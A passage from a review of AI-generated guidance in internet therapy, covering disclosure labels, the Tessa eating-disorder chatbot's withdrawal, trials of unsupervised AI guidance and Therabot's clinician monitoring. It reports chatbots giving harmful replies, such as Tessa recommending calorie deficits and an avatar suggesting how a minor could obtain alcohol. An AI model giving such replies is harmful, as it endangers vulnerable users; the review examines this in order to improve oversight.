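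People also want a human involved, but this can mean several things. In *Artificial intelligence conversational agents in mental health*, Lee, Wright and colleagues (2025) interviewed 29 adults with anxiety and had time to ask 17 of them how much human involvement they wanted. Eleven found AI with no human involvement unacceptable. Many participants wanted to use AI alongside therapy with a person, which is different from wanting a person to approve the AI's messages out of sight. A minority accepted AI with no human involved, partly because people might open up more without fear of being judged, and one called it "better than nothing". Almost everyone expected a human to step in if a patient mentioned self-harm, suicidal thoughts or harming someone else.

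The interviews in *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts* come closest to covering AI drafts that a clinician approves. Ten people aged 13 to 28, all with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, considered supportive messages that AI would generate from their clinical information and their care team would review. Most still disliked the idea. One remembered a teacher who had used AI to write a school recommendation, and said "it hurt a little bit". Those who were more open to AI often said a clinician would have to approve the messages, and one of them would also dislike being able to sense a "robot text". Ten interviews are too few to give reliable proportions, but they suggest that a clinician's approval makes AI messages more acceptable to some people, though still not welcome.

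*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found that higher ratings did not lead people to choose AI. A service whose AI messages are rated highly should therefore not infer that its clients would have chosen them.

Benda et al. and Lee et al. collected responses between September 2022 and February 2023, when few people had much experience with language models. Attitudes to using AI have probably changed since then. The wish to be told when AI is used seems more durable, as the young people interviewed for the 2026 study still asked for openness.

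### Why ratings may not predict treatment outcomes

In most of these experiments, onlookers rated a reply to somebody else's problem. An onlooker can judge whether the reply sounds kind, but can't easily tell whether it picked up the detail that mattered to the person who wrote in. Yin and colleagues improved on this by testing actual recipients, but a recipient can feel heard without getting better.

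Onlookers also tend to read one reply per problem, whereas a client in the postpartum programme received about ten messages over eight weeks. Morris began to recognise the formula only after reading many drafts. Clients could tire of a phrase that seemed warm at first, or get used to an AI they initially disliked, and an experiment with single replies would miss both changes.

A guide's message also has a different purpose, which is to get the client to go out and do the exposure exercise. The client may do it partly because a therapist will read about it afterwards. If so, disclosure could affect adherence more than it affects ratings. Reis and colleagues' results give a small reason not to assume this. People who thought AI was involved said they were less willing to follow the advice, but when offered a link to the service that had supposedly produced it, 18.5% of the AI group saved the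 link, compared with 19.3% of the doctor group and 22.9% of the group told that both were involved.

A few studies have measured changes in people rather than ratings, and their results differ. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, published in August 2026, participants debated one of these beliefs with a chatbot. Their confidence in it fell about 14 percentage points more than a control group's if they thought they were talking to a human, and about 8 points more if they knew it was AI. This comparison excludes 87 people who doubted the human label. In the experiment on political messages, by contrast, the AI label made no significant difference. ICBT guidance seems closer to the debates because it responds to what a person has written about herself, but it also continues for weeks and involves asking her to do something.

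Evidence from medicine also suggests that beliefs about a treatment can affect how well it works. Jain and colleagues cite a study in which every patient took the same antidepressant, but some thought it was a placebo with side effects. The response rate was 14% among those patients and 50% among those who knew they were getting the real drug. By contrast, Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an experiment in which people benefited from a 25-minute emotional conversation whether they believed their partner was human or AI. The most relevant test is the Stockholm trial, which randomised what clients in treatment believed about the source of their feedback. Until larger trials do the same, the rating studies are better evidence about how clients will receive a disclosure than about whether it will make their treatment less effective.

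### What to say when human and AI share the writing

A truthful label is easy to write when AI does everything. It is harder when a model drafts a message and a therapist may or may not change it. Here are three possible wordings, of which the last is an invented example for a service that uses review before sending:

- "Written in collaboration with Koko Bot."
- "An AI-supported chatbot, revised and supplemented by a licensed medical doctor."
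- "An AI program writes the first draft of your weekly feedback. Your therapist, a licensed psychologist, reads your exercise and the draft, and corrects or rewrites it where needed before you see it. Nobody reads your messages at weekends. If you are in danger, call the emergency number. If you would rather have feedback written by a person, tell us."

Koko's note gives the bot's name but does not mention AI. It also does not make clear who the human was, or whether that person wrote most of the message or only pressed a button. Koko's users knew from the service itself that the helpers were peers, but a clinic client who saw a similar note would probably assume the human was a therapist.

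The label from Reis and colleagues is clearer about both the AI and the reviewer's profession, but it would be false in many services because it describes the text as "revised and supplemented" by a doctor. The psychologist in the Stockholm trial approved every message unchanged, so "read and approved" would have been accurate there.

The longer notice tells clients that a person reads both their exercise and the draft before the message arrives, and that nobody will notice a crisis on a Saturday. Clients are likely to rely on this information. Each sentence is also a commitment the service can check. If therapists skip the exercises when they are busy, the notice becomes untrue, and the service has to change either the notice or the workload.

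Under monitoring after sending, the second sentence would have to be something like "A therapist reads the conversation on the next working day." Under alert-based oversight, it would have to be something like "A therapist reads only what the software flags." Clients may find that less comforting, but they need to know it before deciding how much to confide in the program and whether to phone someone instead. Respondents also often worried about privacy in their free-text answers to Benda and colleagues, so the notice should link to a plain account of who stores the client's text and which companies process it.

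The full notice is long, so a service could show it before treatment and put a short line on every message, such as "Drafted by AI, read and approved by your therapist." Some people will still miss it. At the end of their second study, Reis and colleagues asked participants who the stated source had been, and 137 of the 1,367 who finished gave the wrong answer. That was a single online study, and clients who read a notice at the start of a ten-week course will probably remember less. A service may comply with a disclosure law, such as those in some American states, and still have many clients who don't know who writes to them.

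Clients will also take a therapist's approval to mean that she accepts responsibility for the message. When Benda and colleagues asked who was responsible for an error that a professional and a computer program made together, 82% of respondents named the professional and 6% named the company behind the program. A service should therefore not put a therapist's name on drafts that she has no time to read.

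A disclosure also cannot make a false statement in the message true. If the draft says "I was so glad to read about your walk on Tuesday" above the therapist's name, she should delete the sentence unless she has read about the walk.

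## AI guidance that nobody reviews: the Tessa chatbot and later trials

When nobody reviews AI guidance, a bad message goes straight to the client, and the service learns of it only if someone complains. This happened to the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, in May 2023, when people reported that its chatbot Tessa was giving weight-loss advice. Tessa's developers had read an earlier version's conversations every month and tested that version in a randomised trial, but they had done neither with the version that gave this advice.

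### A scripted chatbot and its trial

Tessa grew out of Student Bodies, an online CBT programme for women with strong worries about their weight and shape. The programme worked better when a human moderator gave feedback, according to *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022). But moderators spent more than 45 minutes with participants, and according to the medical news site MDedge, the developers thought it unlikely that a moderated version would spread widely. They turned the programme into eight short text conversations instead. NEDA gave a grant for the work in 2018, Gizmodo reports, and a company called X2AI, later renamed Cass, supplied the chatbot software.

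Users could type anything, but Tessa was rule-based, like Woebot, and its prewritten replies were not always safe. When the chatbot asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user wrote "Don't eat" and received scripted praise. The developers replaced the praise with thanks for thinking about the question, but the new reply still did not address a plan not to eat.

In *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, Sharp, Torous and West (2023) treat a similar reply as evidence that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because X2AI's software also used AI to judge whether a user's comment was positive or negative. That seems to be a misreading, since Chan and colleagues blame the fixed script for the reply and used the AI to correct it.

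Seven of the developers found these lines by reading the transcripts every month between December 2019 and May 2020. They covered up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users in at most 60 hours in total, or about a minute and a half per user. In the comments from 10 March onwards, they found only a few minor errors. Reading that fast can work for a script because its lines repeat, so a reader who spots a bad one can fix it for every later user. It works much less well for generative AI, which writes a new reply each time.

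Chan and colleagues also warned that someone should keep reviewing a chatbot after it is "finalized", because any later change can introduce new faults. They had seen this in January 2020, when a new reminder message broke the command that let users stop Tessa from contacting them.

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a trial in which Tessa's developers randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or a waiting list. Concern about weight and shape fell slightly more in the Tessa group (d = 0.20 at three months and 0.19 at six). Overall eating disorder symptoms also fell more at three months (d = 0.29), but not at six, and the groups did not differ in depression or anxiety.

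The odds of staying free of an eating disorder for six months were about twice as high with Tessa as on the waiting list (odds ratio 2.13, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). For example, if 80% of the women on the waiting list had stayed free of one, about 90% of the Tessa group would have.

This is reasonable evidence that the scripted Tessa was better than nothing for women who did not yet have an eating disorder. Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, pointed out to MDedge that it doesn't show Tessa was better than any other programme. It also doesn't cover people who were already ill. Yet Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the trial's lead author, said that NEDA would offer Tessa to people who screened positive for an eating disorder as well as to those at risk. During development, the team had instead given referral information to people who screened positive. NEDA could have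 kept that rule, or asked for a study of Tessa in this group before offering it to them.

### The upgrade and the weight-loss advice

Tessa went live on NEDA's website in February 2022. Later that year, Cass added an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI to write new answers. In WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023), Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change, but NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said NEDA "was never advised of these changes" and would not have approved them.

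Both statements could be true if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms and nobody at NEDA realised what this one did. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Cass added generative AI to all of its products, so the company may not have considered the effect on people with eating disorders. Either way, the project lacked a rule requiring the eating disorder specialists to try and approve any change to how Tessa produced its replies before it went live.

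Monika Ostroff, who runs an eating disorders association in Massachusetts, warned NEDA about Tessa in October 2022, months before the scandal. She sent screenshots in which the chatbot urged her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. NEDA passed them on, and the language quickly disappeared. Rauws later said the language had come from the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had never written it.

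If she is right, Tessa was already using text from outside the programme the developers had tested. Asking who wrote the offending line might have exposed the larger problem seven months earlier, but NEDA and Cass seem to have treated the line as a single fault to fix. Rauws described another bad answer in early 2023, this time from the generative feature, and said NEDA had reported it. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant.

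NEDA then gave Tessa a more prominent role. On 31 March 2023, it told the five paid staff of its helpline that it would lay them off, a few days after they announced that they had formed a union, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. Thompson told the helpline's volunteers that NEDA would expand its use of AI-assisted technology and described Tessa as a "moderated, fully automated resource". The developers had used "moderated" to mean that the chatbot itself guided users through the programme, but a volunteer could easily have taken it to mean that a person was watching. Thompson later said that the decisions about the helpline and Tessa were separate and that NEDA had not meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection.

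In late May, Sharon Maxwell, an eating disorder consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder herself since childhood, tried Tessa. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and the reply mentioned "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, Tessa soon recommended losing one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Maxwell posted about the exchange on social media and sent NEDA screenshots. Less than 24 hours later, on 30 May, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down.

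TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* reports that Thompson initially blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot. That explanation is hard to accept because Maxwell had opened with a very ordinary question. Cass defended Tessa by saying that it performed well in most cases and encouraged users to see a professional. Becker's Behavioral Health's *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot* gives some support to the second claim. It describes a conversation in which Tessa suggested measuring body fat with skinfold calipers, but also warned against rapid weight loss and advised getting professional help.

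Many doctors would give advice similar to Tessa's to a patient who needed to lose weight. The advice was dangerous because of who received it, so a general filter for harmful content would probably have let it through. A reviewer would have needed to know about eating disorders to catch it.

The number of people who received such advice is unknown. According to The Washington Times (2023), Thompson said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and that NEDA had not seen this kind of reply before. The second point is reassuring only if someone was regularly reading the conversations. At the developers' earlier pace, reading everything from 2,500 users would have taken about 60 hours, or one hour a week between the launch and the withdrawal. Generated replies need slower reading, but even at a quarter of that speed, the work would have taken half a day a week.

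After the withdrawal, Thompson pointed to the trial with 700 women. The eight scripted conversations may well have kept whatever benefit they had, but the trial could not have tested a feature that Cass added after it ended. Sharp and colleagues argue that results from a rule-based chatbot may not carry over to an AI one, or from one version of an AI chatbot to the next. No one could repeat a six-month trial after every upgrade. But Maxwell found the problem in a single conversation, so a few specialists would probably have found it in an afternoon of test conversations.

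The developers are still pursuing the scripted approach. According to a registry entry on Syfrah, Fitzsimmons-Craft is leading a trial for 13- to 17-year-olds who are at risk of an eating disorder but don't already have one.

### Three trials with little or no human review

Researchers have also tested unsupervised AI guidance on purpose. In the trial by Johnson and colleagues, the students with perfectionism could consult ChatGPT or any other AI tool about their workbook. *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* (So, Sekizawa and colleagues, 2026) added automated feedback to a self-guided Japanese programme for depression. *Anna vs. Judith* (Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues, 2026) went furthest by having a language model deliver four weeks of treatment for social anxiety, using either CBT or psychodynamic therapy, which looks for the hidden feelings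 and recurring patterns behind the anxiety.

| Trial | People and comparison | Dropout | Adverse events | Human monitoring of AI replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | 85 students; workbook with or without AI | About 48% did not answer the survey at week 4, and 78% at week 8 | None reported, and no measure described | None described |
| So and colleagues | 1,187 adults; programme with AI, the same programme without it, or waiting list | 52% of the AI group and 60% of the group without AI attended fewer than three of six sessions | No serious events reported | None described |
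| Hlynsson and colleagues | 102 adults; AI-delivered CBT, AI-delivered psychodynamic therapy, or waiting list | 29% and 35% of the AI groups, and 15% of the waiting list, gave no data after treatment | 76% of the 45 people who answered reported at least one negative effect | A psychologist reviewed only replies that users flagged; nobody flagged any |

The Japanese trial is the clearest test of whether automated feedback adds anything, because the two programmes were otherwise identical. In both, users wrote down an upsetting situation and the thoughts that went with it, then worked through those thoughts in steps. In the AI version, software trained on 28,718 earlier records responded to what they wrote, and an animated character offered sympathy or advice. In the other version, users got only neutral phrases such as "Uh-huh".

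At the three-month follow-up, the AI group scored 0.47 points lower on the PHQ-9 than the waiting list (95% confidence interval from 1.13 lower to 0.18 higher; d = 0.10). The group without AI scored 0.62 points lower than the waiting list (d = 0.13), so the AI had no detectable effect on depression. The smallest difference that matters to patients is about 3 points, according to So and colleagues, and the confidence interval makes an average benefit that large unlikely. However, most participants had mild symptoms, which left little room for improvement.

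The AI did help to keep people going. By the sixth week, a little over 40% of the AI group were still doing the weekly exercise, compared with around 30% of the others. People who received a sympathetic message in the first week had about ten times the odds of taking part every week afterwards, so the messages are what So and colleagues credit. That figure probably greatly overstates the messages' effect, because only people who did the first exercise could receive one, and about half of the participants had not done it.

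There are also two reasons not to apply the result directly to current AI. First, the ethics approval number suggests that the committee approved the trial in 2015, long before modern language models. Second, the researchers told participants only that the programme used "the latest technology", so that they would not know which version they had. This made the experiment cleaner, but a service that told users only this would not be disclosing its use of AI.

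Johnson and colleagues used a modern system, but their trial was too small to show much. The differences between the groups ranged from d = 0.28 in favour of AI (for disordered eating) to d = 0.45 in favour of the workbook alone (for stress), and all the confidence intervals included zero. Of the 22 people in the AI group who answered the question, 6 had never used AI for the modules, so the trial tested the effect of suggesting AI more than the effect of AI guidance.

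The workbook advised students to ask the AI for information about techniques rather than personal mental health advice, but one of its sample questions described a student's harsh thoughts about herself and asked the AI to help her stop. Students will probably follow the example rather than the warning, and nobody in this trial was in a position to notice if they did.

Hlynsson and colleagues found large improvements, but much of the change also happened on the waiting list. On a social anxiety scale from 0 to 68, scores fell by 9.6 points with AI psychodynamic therapy, 8.8 with AI CBT and 6.6 on the waiting list. Neither treatment was significantly better than waiting when it ended (d = 0.43 and 0.18). One month later the differences were larger (d = 0.65 and 0.51), and the one for psychodynamic therapy was significant. But the analysis plan in the paper restricts comparisons with the waiting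 list to the end of treatment, and the researchers had not publicly registered a plan before collecting data. The later result justifies running a larger trial but does not yet justify offering the treatment.

The 76% figure for negative effects is hard to interpret. The most common complaints were resurfacing unpleasant memories and more unpleasant feelings, both of which can happen in treatment that works. Hlynsson and colleagues suggest that such reactions can be useful with the right pacing and support, but destabilising without them. Some participants also didn't fill in the questionnaire, and those who had a bad experience may have been less likely to do so. One participant said that the app kept responding no matter what, which became overwhelming, and asked for limits on its use. A human guide might have noticed this and suggested a break.

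### Whether users can do the checking

The Swedish app encrypted conversations on people's own devices and kept no central record. This protected their privacy, and one participant found it easier to be herself with the AI than with a person. It also meant the researchers could not read the conversations or even count the messages. A second AI program checked every reply before the user saw it, but no person did. Human oversight depended on users pressing a button when they thought a reply was inappropriate.

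The fact that users didn't flag replies is weak evidence that the replies were good. A user would probably flag an insult, but someone with social anxiety might be grateful for a reply that told her to skip a party, even though avoiding parties keeps the anxiety going. Maxwell recognised Tessa's advice as harmful partly because she worked in the field.

Even professionals can miss problems in a conversation they are taking part in. In *Intelligent virtual agents in psychotherapy* (Rolvien, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), two psychotherapists played patients in scripted scenarios about suicide and substance use with an avatar running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Both reported that it had given no risky or harmful information. Two other psychotherapists then rated its replies and found problems in 7 of 24 conversations (29%, 95% confidence interval 15% to 49%), three of them highly critical.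 In one, a user who claimed to be underage asked about getting alcohol for a birthday, and the avatar suggested that an 18-year-old sister could buy it.

Newer models may do better, and some of the criticised replies had fairly minor faults. One, for example, explained the dangers of an anaesthetic and suggested consulting a doctor or pharmacist, but offered no crisis support. The contrast between the two pairs of therapists matters more than the 29%. It suggests that a flag button is a useful addition to outside review but a poor substitute for it.

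### The case for unsupervised guidance

The best argument for unsupervised guidance is that many people would otherwise get none. Chan and colleagues report that fewer than 20% of people who develop an eating disorder receive treatment. If Tessa's effect on new cases was real, offering the scripted version to tens of thousands of women could have prevented a lot of illness, more cheaply than any programme with human moderators could. Stockholm University's *Anna vs. Judith*, the project page for the Swedish trial, similarly argues that AI could free treatment from geographic and economic limits. Someone with no other help may reasonably accept a small risk for a small benefit.

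Reading everything also takes a lot of staff time once clients can chat at will. The Swedish app allowed up to 75 messages a day. If a client sends 20 a day for four weeks and a reviewer needs ten seconds for each message and its reply, the review takes 93 minutes, or about 23 minutes a week, which is more than most human guides spend on a client. A service that had to read every word would save money by dropping the AI and going back to weekly messages from a therapist.

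Withholding AI guidance may not stop people from using AI. Johnson and colleagues asked the students in their comparison group not to use AI for the workbook, but three reported using it anyway. Clients of a self-guided programme can also use a general chatbot, which has no information about the treatment unless they provide it.

These are good arguments, but they depend on what the AI is replacing. NEDA had a helpline with human staff and volunteers, so for many callers the alternative to Tessa was a person. Where there is no such service, the alternative to AI guidance is usually a self-guided programme with a fixed text. The AI has to add enough to justify the risk of replies that nobody has reviewed. In the Japanese trial, it added some persistence but no measurable relief from depression. The Swedish trial had no self-guided group for comparison. Modern AI may well do better than the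 Japanese system, but a trial would be needed to establish that.

A service can oversee AI guidance without reading every message. It can read a sample, have specialists test every new version, or assign more staff at first. Therabot's researchers took the last approach, having clinicians read the chatbot's messages after it sent them.

The access argument is also weakest for people at risk of suicide, because the trials provide so little evidence about them. So and colleagues excluded people with severe suicidal ideation. Hlynsson and colleagues excluded anyone who had clear suicidal intent or plans, had attempted suicide in the last three months, or scored 20 or more on the PHQ-9. These precautions were sensible, but they mean that a trial without serious harms shows little about how the AI would respond to a client in crisis. The two AI groups also had only 68 people between them, so a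 serious harm that affects one client in 50 would have had a 25% chance of not occurring in either group.

Initial screening can't solve this for a service, because people who are well enough to start treatment can get worse. The Swedish researchers did not reassess suicide risk during the four weeks of treatment. In the Japanese trial, the researchers had no access to identifying information, so they could not have phoned a participant whose answers worried them.

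A service that screens people also has to decide what to do for those it excludes. In the Swedish trial, a licensed psychologist contacted everyone excluded for suicide risk, explained the decision and told them where to get help. A service without clinical staff would have to do this by automatic message.

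## Therabot: clinicians reading messages after they were sent

Therabot, a therapy chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built, replied to its users immediately, as Tessa did, but people read the conversations soon afterwards. They contacted the user if a reply had been wrong or the user seemed to be in danger. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement with people who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder.

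### Five years of preparation

The psychologist Nicholas Jacobson and the psychiatrist Michael Heinz began work on Therabot in 2019. Jacobson described the early versions in *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), an episode of the podcast *What's Your Problem?* The first version learned from online peer-support forums. When the team told it they felt depressed, it replied that it could hardly get out of bed and wanted its life to be over. The second learned from training videos for therapists. It tended to answer "mm hmm" and often traced the user's problems to their parents within about five turns. Clinicians were happy with about one reply in ten.

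The team then wrote its own training material. Members composed both sides of imaginary sessions, using the manuals of treatments that had worked in trials, and a colleague checked each dialogue. By mid-2022, about 90% of the model's replies were what the team wanted. The team spent the next two years on safety, trying to provoke harmful replies, such as weight-loss tips for someone already too thin, and writing new dialogues wherever the model failed. About 100 people spent more than 100,000 hours on the project. The trial still revealed a kind of error the team had not anticipated.

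### What the trial found

The trial ran from March to August 2024, according to its registry entry, *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*. The researchers recruited 210 adults through social media advertisements and randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a summary of the paper on a British research blog, reports that 68% had major depression, 55% had generalised anxiety disorder and 42% were at high risk of an eating disorder, so many were in more than one group. For the first four weeks, the app prompted users daily to start a conversation, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

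| Outcome | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (average fall on the PHQ-9) | 6.1 points with Therabot, 2.6 on the waiting list | 7.9 points with Therabot, 4.2 on the waiting list |
| Generalised anxiety (advantage over the waiting list) | d = 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.30) | d = 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
| Concern about weight (advantage over the waiting list) | d = 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | d = 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

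These effects are large, but the intervals are wide, so the true effects could be modest. The gap on the PHQ-9 at four weeks was 3.5 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations of the change scores. This is slightly more than the 3 points that So and colleagues treat as the smallest difference that matters to patients. The 51% drop in depressive symptoms that most news reports cited is less informative because it describes the Therabot group alone. At eight weeks, the waiting-list group had improved by more than half as much as the Therabot group.

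Linda Michaels, a psychologist who chairs an organisation that promotes psychotherapy, objected in a letter to MindSite News, *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, that the developers had tested their own product against no treatment. She wrote that talking about one's problems usually helps, even if the listener is a pet. Jacobson answered on the podcast that a first trial has to establish whether the treatment beats no treatment, since many people can't get a therapist. That is a fair reason for the design, but Michaels's objection still holds because the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the therapy that the team had spent five years writing.

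### Who read the messages and how often they stepped in

Trained staff checked all of Therabot's replies after users had received them. For the first half of the trial, Jacobson, alongside colleagues, monitored every message users sent or received, usually within about an hour. Users had agreed in advance to let people read their messages.

Staff contacted users for two reasons. One was that Therabot had replied inappropriately. Several users described symptoms of a sexually transmitted infection and asked how to treat them, and Therabot assessed the symptoms and suggested treatments instead of referring the users to a doctor. Jacobson thought the advice was fairly reasonable, but the team did not want a therapy chatbot to give it, so staff contacted all of these users and recommended that they see a physician.

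The other reason was risk to the user. Hepburn reports in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* that when a classifier detected signs of a crisis, a flashing button offered a direct connection to the emergency number 911, the 988 suicide line or a text-based crisis service. A member of the team also called or texted the user to assess the danger. Therabot kept responding even if the user refused the call, because Jacobson thought it safer for people to stay with something they were already willing to use.

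Staff intervened 15 times over a user's safety and 13 times to correct Therabot, or about 14 and 12 times per 100 users, although some people may have needed more than one intervention. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,600 in total if the average covers all 106 users. If Therabot replied once to each message, staff intervened for safety about once per 1,800 exchanges and made a correction about once per 2,100.

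The second figure counts only the mistakes that a reader noticed and thought worth a call or message, and a single contact may have dealt with several bad replies, so it is not Therabot's error rate. Readers also differ in what they notice. When two psychotherapists rated the same replies for Rolvien and colleagues, they gave identical ratings in only 13 of 60 cases, and in 10 cases they differed by more than two points. A second person reading a sample of the Therabot conversations might have found more to correct.

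### Which mistakes can wait an hour

How well staff can repair a bad reply depends on how soon the client might act on it and whether anyone could undo the result.

The medical advice was well suited to correction after it was sent. If a user reads a plausible suggestion about an infection on Tuesday evening and hears on Wednesday that she should see a doctor, the delay has probably done her little harm. A muddled explanation of an exercise can also be corrected later, as long as the correction arrives before the client next plans to do it. But if a reply encourages someone with social anxiety to skip a party on Saturday, the correction has to arrive before Saturday.

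Diet advice like Tessa's is harder to judge. One evening of eating too little may do limited physical harm, but someone with an eating disorder may remember that a therapy program approved of it, whatever staff say the next day. An hour's delay is clearly too long if the reply tells a suicidal person about a method, agrees that her family would be better off without her, or urges her to confront a violent partner that night. Jacobson said people who had trouble sleeping often used Therabot in the middle of the night, when a clinician is least likely to be awake to read the messages.

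If a clinician reads a mistaken reply an hour after Therabot sent it, a user who writes once a minute will have received 60 more replies by then, and each may build on the mistake. The clinician then has to correct a chatbot the user has come to trust. Therabot's users rated their working relationship with it about as highly as outpatients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

Reading the messages takes little staff time. At ten seconds for each message and its reply, all 27,600 exchanges would take 77 hours, or 43 minutes per user over the whole trial, compared with a median of 146 minutes per patient for the human guides in Brunner and colleagues' review. Reading them promptly costs more, because somebody has to be on duty at all hours. Covering every hour of the week takes 168 hours of staff time, while reading for a trial of this size would have filled perhaps 20 of them in the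 busiest weeks. A larger service could use more of that time. If clients each sent 65 messages a week, a single post staffed day and night could keep up with about 900 clients at most.

### Having a human look only when software raises an alert

Jacobson does not expect anyone to read every message once Therabot leaves research. He told the podcast that he wants less human oversight than in the trial, but always some, with software flagging what a human should see. Ordinary internet treatment has used this kind of alert-based oversight for years.

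Iterapi alerts the therapist by email, text message and on-screen notice when a client reports suicidal thoughts or scores above 20 on the PHQ-9. A service needs both alerts because either problem can occur without the other. The PHQ-9 has nine questions, each scored from 0 to 3, so a client who gives the highest answer on suicidal thoughts and scores 1 on everything else has a total of only 11. Another client can reach 24 without any suicidal thoughts. Iterapi also logs when people sign in and open modules, so a therapist can notice when somebody stops doing so. Vlaescu and colleagues mention at least two unpublished studies, one with more than 2,400 participants, that ran automatically from registration to follow-up, with therapists only answering questions or moderating forums.

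An alert based on a questionnaire can't go out until the client fills one in, so if a client does this every Monday and becomes suicidal on a Tuesday, the alert goes out six days later. For this reason, a trial with depressed adolescents, *Evaluating the Efficacy of Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, combined weekly questionnaires with daily checks of scores and messages. Therapists followed up any suicidal thoughts immediately by email and phone. The researchers also collected participants' addresses and told them that confidentiality would be broken in an emergency.

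Some AI services now apply alerts to the conversation. The review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that human moderators for the chatbots Clare and Emohaa monitored conversations and reviewed flagged content. It rates Therabot's oversight as the most rigorous. Most of the other studies it covers reported no human monitoring.

*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports a 2026 pilot of another chatbot in which 8% of participants set off at least one alert. A clinician promptly reviewed every alert and found none serious enough for a phone call, so by that standard all were false alarms. A service with 1,000 similar clients would have to check alerts from about 80 people, which is tolerable if each review is quick. But the pilot excluded people at higher risk, such as those with suicidal thoughts.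 Therabot's users were more unwell, and staff made about 14 safety contacts per 100 users, so a clinic should expect far more work than the pilot suggests. Jacobson acknowledges that Therabot's classifier also raised false alarms, for example when people talked about death without intending to act on it.

Missed alarms are harder to count, because someone has to read the conversations that the software did not flag. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) reports that the software missed 3 potentially high-risk conversations out of 800, or 0.38%. Most conversations involve no crisis, so this rate understates how often the software misses people who need help. It would have missed one in ten if 30 of the 800 conversations were high-risk, and half if only 6 were. Rolvien and colleagues report an older result with a more relevant denominator, the number of explicit self-harm prompts. GPT-3.5,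 a model long since replaced, flagged 56.6% of them and missed 43.4%. Current models probably do much better, but a service would need the same kind of figure for its own software.

Clinicians also miss some people at risk of suicide. MindSite News cites a report that roughly half of those who die by suicide are in treatment for a mental disorder at the time, and notes that most deny suicidal intent when a clinician asks. An alert system could miss some cases and still improve on a therapist who reads messages once a week.

 

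A classifier that looks for signs of crisis would not have flagged a question about an infection, so Therabot's medical advice might have gone unnoticed if nobody had been reading every message. The tool that Szoke describes in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* covers inadequate AI replies as well as risky statements from users. This solves part of the problem, but the tool's designers still have to decide in advance what counts as inadequate.

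Some harms also build up without any single bad message. Dominic Candido, a psychologist with no part in the project, told Valley News (2026) that he limits his own availability because a helper available 24 hours a day can create dependency. Heinz said in the same article that some users seemed disappointed when the trial ended. Someone who reads a client's conversations in order can notice that she now writes at three every morning and has stopped mentioning her friends. An alert that scores one message at a time would miss this. A service that relies on alerts could catch more of these changes by having a clinician read some complete conversations each week, including ones with no alerts.

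### Whether the safety record belongs to the chatbot

The trial tested Therabot and its monitors together, so its results can't show that Therabot would be safe without them. Heinz and colleagues noted no adverse events, according to *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, but staff had stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, and nobody knows what would have happened if they hadn't. A trial with 106 users could also have missed a rare but serious harm.

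Jacobson acknowledges in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* that the Therabot trial "involved human monitoring" and that no generative AI is ready to treat people without it. He would base the amount of oversight on the evidence of safety.

The 28 contacts in some 27,600 exchanges were probably too few to explain much of the improvement in symptoms. But all the users knew that people were reading their messages, and some may have worked harder or felt less alone because of it. Even a few contacts could also matter for safety, since one phone call can prevent a death without changing a group's average symptom score.

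Two other contributors to the Academy's publication caution against treating human monitoring as permanent. Hank Greely would require a human until there is solid evidence that the AI does at least as well alone, and puts the burden of proof on those promoting it. Robert Levenson points out that humans tire and lose concentration, which Jacobson's sleepless weeks illustrate in a small way. Levenson wants researchers to compare how often terrible events happen with chatbots and with human therapists.

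More evidence may come soon, because Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* reported in July 2026 that several trials in different clinical settings were finishing or about to start. Jacobson and Heinz have also founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring the chatbot into use, which makes independent trials more important. As of August, people could use Therabot only in approved studies, and Heinz could not say when or whether it would reach the market.

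Jacobson said in 2025 that he planned to compare Therabot with human therapists next. That comparison would answer Michaels's complaint about the waiting list, but if staff again read every message, it would not show how much monitoring Therabot needs. To find out, researchers could randomly assign users to two groups, with staff reading every message in one and responding only to alerts in the other. Clinicians could then read all the conversations from both groups and count the serious problems that staff had missed or reached too late.

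## The Stockholm trial: a psychologist approving each message before it was sent

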